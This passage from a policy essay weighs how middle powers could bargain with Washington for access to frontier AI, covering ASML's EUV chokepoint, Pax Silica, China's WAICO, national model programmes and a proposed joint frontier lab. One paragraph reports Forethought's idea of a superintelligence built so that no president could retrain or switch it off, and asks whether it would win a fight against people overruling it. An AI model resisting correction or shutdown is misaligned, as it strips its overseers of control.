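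ASML has therefore given the United States a lot of leverage over China, but there is little sign that it has given the Netherlands much leverage over the United States. The June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models covered Dutch users like all other foreign users.

### When a chokepoint gives leverage

If the Dutch government answered another such ban by stopping ASML's deliveries, its response would take months to hurt, while the ban would take effect the same evening. Chipmakers already have roughly 300 EUV machines. If ASML adds about 60 a year, six months without deliveries would leave them with about 9% fewer than planned. Refusing to service the existing machines would hurt sooner, because they need spare parts and ASML's engineers.

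Most of those machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so TSMC and Samsung would be hurt first. The US government could also block exports of the light sources from San Diego, which would leave ASML unable to deliver new machines to anyone.

Even a small shortfall would matter more now than it used to. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites an estimate by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis that AI chips took 9% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025, and would take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. TSMC could have dealt with a shortage in 2025 by making fewer phone chips, but by 2027 it would have few left to cut.

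Japan tried to use a chokepoint in July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour. It tightened controls on exports of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers bought mainly from Japanese suppliers. The chipmakers kept their factories running, looked for other suppliers and made more of the chemicals at home. They depended less on Japan by the time it lifted the restrictions in 2023.

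China had more success against the Netherlands in October 2025. The Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in southern China, which packaged most of those chips. Carmakers began to run short within weeks, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control. The chips cost pennies, but carmakers kept small stocks and couldn't approve substitutes quickly.

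Nexperia's headquarters were under Dutch law and its main packaging plant was under Chinese law. Liu and Turobov think governments should watch for this kind of split. They compared 117 policy documents with a 137-element map of the AI supply chain. The documents tend to name familiar end products, such as language models, and leave out materials, packaging and networking hardware. Some governments may therefore have leverage they don't know about.

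Other middle powers have chokepoints. Germany's Zeiss has no rival in EUV mirrors, and Japanese companies make nearly all the light-sensitive chemicals that EUV machines need. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory in AI chips, but their position is weaker because America's Micron also makes it. *The Future's Not Set* proposes that middle powers pool such positions and bargain for access together. It argues that even if the coalition fell apart, the attempt would have cost far less than a failed $500 billion project to build a model. Washington would find a joint refusal harder to punish than one by the Netherlands alone, but it could offer each member a private deal.

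When a country controls a critical part of the supply chain, its customers have a reason to move production elsewhere. Washington has pressed TSMC for years to build factories in Arizona, and in January 2026 Taiwan agreed, as part of a trade deal, that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States. Each new factory in Arizona slightly reduces Taiwan's leverage over the United States.

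### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of a chokepoint also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues combine two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium, into four scenarios.

If progress is fast and the premium is large, they expect a "Chokepoint World", in which one company or a small group develops systems that nobody else can copy. Labs learn to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict access to the best models. Some middle powers may do best by finding a position in the supply chain where cutting them off would harm the United States.

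The other scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". Their names suggest which combination of the two variables each describes. The table's advice for these three follows from those variables and may differ from Carnegie's.

| Scenario | Progress | Premium | What would help a middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A hold on the supply chain, to trade for access |
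| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A place in the top tier, won through alliances, and slower work on alternatives |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganising companies and public services quickly, since good models are easy to get |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Steady adoption in industries where the country is already strong |

Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to hedge and gather information, but warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan, for example, invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s and would be much worse off today if it hadn't.

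At the end of 2026, AI progress is fast, but the advantage of frontier models over open-weight ones depends on the task. A tax office that can manage with open-weight models is in the "Transform or Die" scenario, while a team defending a power grid is closer to "Chokepoint World".

### Leicht's case for being needed

Leicht's broader idea of a chokepoint includes ordinary industry. If AI makes cognitive work plentiful, whatever AI can't supply becomes scarce, and countries that supply it gain. His examples include German and Japanese factories and South Korean robotics. He wants governments to buy enough computing power to run essential models at home, and then concentrate on making these industries easier to automate.

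Because he sees AI as a force multiplier, he also thinks such industries would give allies leverage in Washington. Suppose the United States has 100 units of capacity, its allies have 80 and China has 180. If Chinese AI raised China's output by 20%, to 216, the United States alone would need AI that more than doubled its output to keep up. If its allies used the same AI, a 20% increase across the whole group would be enough, so Washington would have a selfish reason to share its models.

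Leicht adds in *Forging a Pax Silica* that German voters are more likely to support making industrial components with American AI than a national attempt to build models. The plan would still leave Germany with better factories if AI matters less than he expects.

Leicht doesn't assume the Americans will be generous. On 13 May 2026, a month before the ban, a post listed in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, warned that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". In his interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, he said many factors were pulling allies away from close integration and towards a worse outcome. He advises them to negotiate early because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

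### Caffarra's objection

Leicht developed the industrial part of this plan in a later essay, "Alliance Engine". Cristina Caffarra, who has spent much of her career on competition cases, replied furiously in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She quotes his claim that allies with manufacturing capacity could "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return". Leicht wants governments to encourage joint ventures between European manufacturers and American labs, and to relax rules on industrial data. He argues that the two sides' contributions would then be too closely integrated for either to take what the other had brought.

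Caffarra thinks this would move Europe's dependence "from the cloud into the factory". To be useful there, a model would need a company's designs, trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and margins, and it would process them on a hyperscaler's machines. In her November essay, she doubts that the information would stay local. She also argues that profits go to whoever has the better alternatives, and that a factory built around one American model soon has no alternatives.

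A standard bargaining model, developed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, shows how much this could matter. Each side gets what it could earn without the deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose a German toolmaker and an American lab can earn €100 million a year together. At first, the toolmaker could instead earn €60 million using an open-weight model, and the lab could earn €10 million by using its chips for someone else. Five years later, switching has become expensive for the toolmaker, while the lab has learned enough to work with one of the toolmaker's rivals.

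| | Toolmaker's alternative | Lab's alternative | Toolmaker gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | €60 million | €10 million | €75 million | €25 million |
| After five years | €20 million | €30 million | €45 million | €55 million |
| After five years, if the toolmaker can still switch | €60 million | €30 million | €65 million | €35 million |

Nobody has broken the contract or made the partnership less productive, but the toolmaker still loses €30 million a year, mostly because it can no longer switch. Brookings takes a position between Leicht's and Caffarra's. It rejects self-sufficiency but wants middle powers to keep a real choice of suppliers.

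Caffarra's main precedent is the app store. European companies built businesses on American platforms and expected fair terms because the platforms needed their apps. But there were two big stores and about two million apps, so the stores set the terms. The comparison fits a medium-sized toolmaker better than ASML, which has no competitor in EUV. Silicon Continent is more hopeful about machine tools, because a lab will struggle to collect the gains if manufacturers keep full control of their data.

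That condition is hard to combine with Leicht's call for looser data rules. He does recognise the danger, comparing countries that buy cheap AI to early 19th-century weavers, who benefited from cheap factory yarn until the power loom arrived.

Caffarra wants Europe to build its own AI infrastructure, but the EU's record with gigafactories suggests that this would be slow. Her point that open-weight models already give European companies an alternative is more useful for the next few years, although companies will keep that alternative only if they pay to remain able to switch.

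### What would keep the stronger side to its promise

Any access guarantee has to hold even once the United States could do without its partner. Suppose breaking the deal would bring Washington a one-off gain, while the partner's contribution is worth V a year. If p is the probability each year that Washington will still need the contribution the next year, it loses an expected V × p/(1 − p) by breaking the deal. That is nine years of contributions if p is 90%, but only one year if p is 50%. The deal can therefore fail once Washington expects a replacement, even if none exists yet.

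Grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit data centre construction in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Forethought proposes that middle powers offer secure sites in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. It thinks labs would welcome this because data centres abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with their own government.

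The host could enforce such a deal by cutting off the electricity, which works as fast as cutting off a model. But the site has to be large enough to matter. Microsoft's site at Sines in Portugal would be a small loss next to Anthropic's in Indiana, which has about thirty times as much power. A company would also be the one making the promise, and Anthropic couldn't have kept such a promise in June without breaking American law. The host takes on a military risk too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to hurt a rival.

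The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest with this approach, hosting American data centres and investing in the United States. Chatham House says aligning with a superpower this way brings advanced technology quickly but leaves the junior partner exposed if the superpower's priorities change.

**Buying shares in labs.** Forethought also suggests that governments invest billions or even trillions in the leading AI companies once they go public, in return for access. Shareholders can influence a company, but they can't exempt it from export law. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, but it lost access to Fable 5 in June along with every other customer. The state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar also own shares in Anthropic, and the order made no exception for either country.

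Shares make more sense as financial insurance. If AI companies end up with most of the gains from AI, their foreign owners will get part of the money back. Norway's state fund already owns more than 1% of most large American technology companies.

**Adopting AI widely** gives labs more foreign customers, and so a strong reason to lobby against an export ban. But a ban usually hurts the buyer more than the seller. In the earlier example, where American suppliers take 10% of the gains from AI, a ban would cost them $30 billion a year in European sales, but Europe would lose more than that even with a good open-weight model to fall back on. The suppliers would lose even less if chips were scarce and other customers were waiting to buy them.

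The United States has its own commercial reason to keep exporting. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that the country should become the world's default AI supplier before China offers a credible alternative. Leicht says in *Import Imperatives* that he wrote that report with Winter-Levy and two others, so the similarities between his proposals and Carnegie's shouldn't count as independent support.

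This commercial motive could disappear just when access matters most. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government that expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage will guard its systems closely, even from third parties. The June order was a brief example of this. Foreign spending on AI, however large, would not reassure an official who sees a model as a weapon.

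### Turning to China, and Forethought's other threats

Forethought thinks middle powers need a credible alternative to pleading with Washington, and that siding with China is the only one. If the United States refused them adequate access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that politicians today are far from considering this.

The threat would be hard to carry out. ASML can't build EUV machines for China without parts from San Diego. Taiwan is one of the countries Forethought has in mind, but its threat wouldn't be credible because China claims it as its own territory. Most European countries also depend on the United States for defence against Russia, which buys many of its electronic components from China. A country that did switch would need a guarantee from Beijing, which used both rare earths and Nexperia's chips as leverage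 within a single month.

Even a small step towards China can provoke Washington. In January 2026 Canada agreed to let in a limited number of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff, in return for better treatment of its farm exports. Trump first approved of the deal, then threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods. Downloading Chinese open-weight models is a much less risky way for a country to have an alternative without changing sides.

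Another proposal, which Forethought credits to the AI Futures Project, is to give allies kill switches for American data centres. Allies would keep supplying chips, and could destroy the data centres if the United States later withdrew their access to AI. This would give the United States a reason to keep to the deal even after it no longer needed it. But the United States would have to let foreign governments destroy its most valuable machines, and a hacker or a false alarm might trigger the switches.

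As a last resort, Forethought suggests that allies demand that any American superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States would still be free to grow as rich as it wanted. The promise would bind only if no future president could retrain the system, switch it off or build another without the restriction. Forethought accepts that Americans might find this insane, since it would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Allies would also struggle to verify the promise, because they would need to know whether the AI would win a fight against people trying to overrule it, and they could not learn that by inspecting its training.

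A more modest arrangement would exchange access and equipment in small instalments, so that neither side ever delivered much more than the other. ASML would keep delivering and servicing machines as long as American labs kept supplying US allies with current models. The Dutch would also need Washington to allow the supply of parts from San Diego, and the deal would work only while both sides expected to need each other. An American start-up called Substrate is developing a rival machine that prints chips with X-rays, and it hopes to start production in 2028. If officials in Washington believed Substrate would meet that date, ASML would start losing leverage well before Substrate sold any chips.

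## Pooling resources and choosing alliances

A country with a single chokepoint loses its leverage once someone else learns to do the same job, so a group of countries with several chokepoints would be harder to replace. Together, the middle powers have large economies, good engineers and much of the chip supply chain. So far, though, most of them have joined a group run from Washington instead of forming their own.

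### Pax Silica and its price

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The other founding signatories were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

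A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes Pax Silica as non-binding. Members get access to shared investments, and Washington hopes to draw them into joint projects and export controls. The early projects are small. IANS's *AI security* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary in charge, on a $50 million aid package for a logistics platform in Panama and a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford. The AI Opportunity Statement is mostly symbolic, but its signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

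The EU signed Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, after France initially opposed it. Finland, Greece and Sweden were already individual members, according to the list in the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe weakens its bargaining position by lacking a common semiconductor policy, and that a divided Europe suits American strategy.

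The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signing as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. The timing was awkward, because the ban on foreign access to Anthropic's best models was still in force that day. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia had belonged to Pax Silica for six months when the ban began, and none of them got an exemption. Membership may well make their mineral supplies safer, but it did not protect their access to Anthropic's best models.

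In November, ten countries signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The EU and Canada are not among them. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund whose financing is still unclear. The fund would equal about three hours of investment by the four biggest American spenders.

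The larger drawback of membership may be that it limits what else a country can join. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft described Pax Silica as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" and said a country could not combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when officials meant to send it or whether they would change it first.

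The wording's immediate target was China's rival organisation, but it didn't name China. Brookings points out that it could also cover a project unconnected to China, such as a shared European and Japanese cloud. American officials would decide whether it does, so a cautious government in Tokyo or Berlin might ask Washington before starting one. Chatham House treats this as a normal part of aligning with a superpower, since aligned states stop seeking alliances with other middle powers.

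### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's alternative has a more formal structure. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based there. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. Xi Jinping called the organisation an answer to the Global South and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

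António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes him saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", which is a fair complaint about how a few countries and companies run AI today. But the founding agreement's aims, as Xinhua reports them, are very general. They include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and it is hard to see what any member would have to do differently.

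The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* contrasts Washington's offer of investment and shared controls with Beijing's offer of models that anyone can download. A country therefore doesn't need to join WAICO to get Beijing's models. British and Korean companies already use Chinese open-weight models while their governments belong to Pax Silica. WAICO membership would be worth more if Beijing restricted its best models and made exceptions for friendly countries. Reuters reported that Beijing was considering restrictions, but not that it planned exceptions.

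For Japan, Britain or the EU, joining WAICO would therefore bring little and could lose them their place in Pax Silica. Brazil and Indonesia may see it differently, because a training programme costs them nothing and their ties to Washington are looser. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups by August. It has minerals that Washington wants, so how Washington treats it will show whether the US intends to apply what it drafted.

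### Two national programmes

Japan and South Korea are the most promising partners for a group that middle powers would run, because both have funded programmes that are more focused than the EU's gigafactories.

Japan's Noetra, which has 44 investors, is building models that take in images, sound and sensor readings as well as text, so that they can control machines. Its participants include Sony, Honda, SoftBank and the robotics software company Preferred Networks. Japanese factories hold decades of data on how machines behave, which no American lab can collect from the internet. Companies won't hand such data to competitors, but they can use federated training, in which each factory trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights. A central computer combines these changes.

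Noetra's planned cluster has 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Each does roughly eight times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the cluster should have the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, nearly three times that of Huawei's Horinger campus and an eighth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Noetra aims to have its first broad model around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. By then it may face strong Chinese competition, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about four and a half times as many in use as Japan.

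South Korea runs its programme as a knockout competition. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and Upstage, and planned to spend about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million). It gives the teams chips, data and help with hiring, reviews them every six months and drops the weakest until two remain. The target is 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

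At the first review, in January 2026, the government dropped Naver and NC AI. Naver, the country's biggest internet company, had built part of its model with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, which the judges decided wasn't independent enough. The independence rule makes Korean engineers learn every step themselves, but it also prevents them from adapting a model that somebody else has released, which is the cheapest way to get a good one.

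The results are respectable for a budget that would cover less than three days of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending. South Korea produced eight of the models on Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025, far fewer than the United States or China, and added four more in the first half of 2026. But the list includes models that are notable for different reasons and doesn't rank them, and Brookings judges that the Korean models are still behind the best American and Chinese systems. The competition also depends on American hardware. In October 2025, Nvidia promised more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies.

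### Proposals for a middle-power group

Mark Carney has made the most prominent case for cooperation. At Davos in January 2026, he described the state of the international order as "a rupture, not a transition", according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. His remedy is to build coalitions issue by issue among countries with enough in common to act (Hague, 2026). In September, Carney welcomed the idea of Canada becoming the EU's first associate member. Trump suggested that this could be a "hostile act" and threatened heavy tariffs, according to *Trump shattered Canada's old US relationship* (Gillies, 2026).

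British ministers have proposed narrower cooperation, covering AI security. Liz Kendall's April plan included using a July meeting of national institutes to publish British best practice on testing models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it.

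Britain is well placed to lead on testing because it has the most experience and other governments already use its software. It would be less convincing as the leader of anything Washington disliked, because it signed both the first Pax Silica declaration and the San Francisco one. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek agreement on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that both the United States and China would have to take part. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* suggests a smaller start, in which Britain and Canada work together to deploy AI instead of pursuing bigger models.

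Brookings has the most detailed plan, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Countries would share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres and testing, and each would keep control of the applications it builds on these shared resources. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where it matters who controls the system. American and Chinese companies could still sell there, but customers would always have an alternative.

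The money would come largely from joint procurement. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1% of that to shared AI and robotics projects would create €20 billion in orders a year, twice the gigafactories' total public budget. A company with firm orders can borrow against them, as Airbus did with its first aircraft. Japanese and Korean suppliers could bid for the European contracts, and European suppliers for Japanese and Korean ones. Defence already has a similar arrangement, in which Canada has joined the EU's €150 billion SAFE programme and its companies can bid for the work.

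But if the shared products cost 20% more than American ones, the public bodies ordering them would pay a hidden subsidy of several billion euros a year, and hospitals might fairly ask why it came out of their budgets. World trade rules also limit favouritism in public buying, although Brookings wants governments to make bolder use of the rules' security exceptions.

Brookings cites Gaia-X, a European cloud project that began in 2020, as a warning. Gaia-X had an association, many working groups and little capital, with no single company responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American hyperscalers. Brookings therefore wants a few governments and companies to begin with one funded project built around Noetra, with members' rights tied to what they contribute. It calls the overall aim modest but puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years,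 while the most likely European and national sources could supply only tens of billions.

Most of what governments have actually signed belongs to the two superpowers' groups:

| Initiative | Status in late 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration | 25 signatories by August | Small projects, including $50 million for Panama |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten signatories | $250 million fund proposed |
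| WAICO | 29 founding members | 5,000 training places promised |
| Noetra | Under way in Japan | 44 investors |
| South Korea's model competition | Under way | About $390 million planned |
| Joint procurement by middle powers | Proposed by Brookings | None |
| Joint frontier lab | Proposed by Leicht | None |

### What a joint frontier lab would cost

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, written just after the June ban, sets out what a shared attempt at the frontier would take. He has long advised middle powers against training their own models, and invites readers to treat the essay as either a plan or a proof that the plan is hopeless. His estimate comes to about $500 billion over four years:

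| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Keeping voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Compute to use before the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid connections | $13 billion |
| Renting foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

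Some of the smaller items don't add up. Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year, but four years of their pay would cost less than $5 billion. He also allows $3 billion for the running cost of electricity, but at $80 a megawatt-hour, powering 5.5 gigawatts of data centres would cost nearly $4 billion in a single year. These errors partly cancel out, and neither matters much in a total of $500 billion.

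A bigger worry is that the joint lab may have too few chips. Three million Blackwells have roughly the computing power of 7.5 million H100s, more than four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass that level in the second half of 2027, long before the joint lab is fully built. Newer chips would give the lab more computing power for the same money, and it would have far fewer customers to serve than OpenAI does. Even so, $500 billion looks closer to the minimum than to a generous budget.

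Current spending points to a similar figure. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion and growing fast, while Leicht's total averages $125 billion a year. The table divides both sums among plausible members in proportion to their GDP, using rounded figures for 2026.

| Member | GDP | Share of $50 billion a year | Share of $125 billion a year | Share of $125 billion if only the EU, Canada and Australia join |
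|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $22.0 trillion | $29.9 billion | $74.7 billion | $104.6 billion |
| Japan | $4.4 trillion | $6.0 billion | $14.9 billion | – |
| United Kingdom | $4.2 trillion | $5.7 billion | $14.3 billion | – |
| Canada | $2.4 trillion | $3.3 billion | $8.2 billion | $11.4 billion |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | $2.6 billion | $6.5 billion | – |
| Australia | $1.9 trillion | $2.6 billion | $6.5 billion | $9.0 billion |

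If all six members took part, the larger sum would be about 0.34% of their combined GDP. Britain would pay roughly £11 billion a year, which is less than it spends on its nuclear deterrent but sixteen times the October AI package. South Korea would pay about sixteen times the entire budget of its model competition. Rich countries can find such sums when they are alarmed enough. In 2025, for example, Germany approved €500 billion of borrowing for infrastructure over twelve years.

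The six are unlikely to join together, though. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would sign up, because they rely on American protection and Washington could offer each a private exemption. He expects the EU, Canada and Australia to begin without them, which would raise the annual cost to nearly 0.5% of the members' GDP.

### Hosts, votes and chips

The lab's data centres would need 5–6 gigawatts, compared with about 2 gigawatts for all of Europe's AI data centres today. Leicht would spread them across places with spare power, such as Australia, Scandinavia and Spain (renewables) and France and Finland (nuclear). He notes that Germany, which usually builds slowly, built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months in 2022.

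He wants the lab to operate like a private company, with about seven founders whom researchers respect. Existing firms such as Mistral would supply staff but not management. Each country would appoint a minister-level "project czar" to deal with the lab, and would commit most of its money at the start, so that it would lose that money if it left early. If the lab succeeded, the governments would own something very valuable.

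The EU would pay between 60% and 84% of the cost and would expect a matching share of the votes. Canada and Australia might then find that they had exchanged dependence on Washington for dependence on Brussels. Friendly governments do cut each other off, as Italy did in March 2021 when it used new EU export rules to block 250,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine bound for Australia. For members' access to survive a crisis, a coalition would need to give each of them a copy of the model weights and enough compute at home to run the model.

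Nvidia would have to sell the lab about 750,000 chips a year, roughly an eighth of what it is expected to make in 2026. The US government could stop these sales with one rule. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the chips stop coming. Under this plan, Nvidia would lobby for the project to protect its own supplies. Brookings thinks that using these products as weapons would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

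The shield also depends on American officials believing that the project will fail. They might tolerate a European lab they consider a waste of money, but its first strong model would give them a reason to stop the next delivery. The lab would also need American help in its early years, because AI agents now do much of the work at frontier labs and the best agents are American. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building competing ones.

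Even with enough money and chips, the joint lab might not reach the frontier. Leicht expects getting there to take about two years after launch if all goes well. Meta may invest more in 2026 than the lab would spend in an average year, yet he counts Meta among the companies struggling to keep up.

Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a lab that stays a few months behind. He argues that if Washington withholds the best models, a second-best model won't help, and if it doesn't, countries can simply buy American. But access can also be interrupted temporarily, and a slightly older model would have been quite useful to a British ministry during the June ban. Governments could jointly adapt open-weight models for that purpose at a tiny fraction of the cost. Leicht's $500 billion, which he doesn't expect governments to spend, is therefore hard to justify unless they expect a long and complete cut-off.

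### Rules as joint influence

Middle powers can also pool their laws, which costs far less. A lab may ignore a rule in Chile, but the same rule in twenty large markets would be harder to avoid. To see how close middle powers are to having the same rules, Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, official guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions provision by provision, including Britain, Japan, the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, test models, ban dangerous uses and report serious incidents, and recorded where they found none. They left out defence, where many of the rules are secret.

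Many of the governments have provisions in the same areas. Sixteen of the twenty cover at least three of the four areas, and eleven cover all four. But only five have more than one provision in each area, and most provisions aren't binding. The bans cover uses of AI almost four times as often as model capabilities, so authorities can usually act only after someone has misused AI. Like the British institute, nearly all the bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on the results.

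Researchers disagree about how far such rules could reach. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a lab can sell the same model everywhere and just attach more paperwork in Europe. Paperwork alone was not enough for the companies that rebuilt their databases to comply with EU privacy law. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market costs too much. If that is right, a common standard for testing dangerous capabilities would affect users far beyond the countries that adopted it, while common disclosure rules would mostly produce more documents.

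Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to begin. Schwab and colleagues found gaps in how countries combine related incidents that are each too small to report, and in duties to report near misses. Suppose a popular model starts giving slightly wrong drug doses, and a few patients fall ill in each of eight countries. Each case may be too minor to trigger a report, so no regulator sees the pattern. A shared register would reveal it without needing American chips. But each country would have to pass a law requiring labs to contribute, and governments that have just promised Washington pro-growth policies over strict regulation may be slow to do so.
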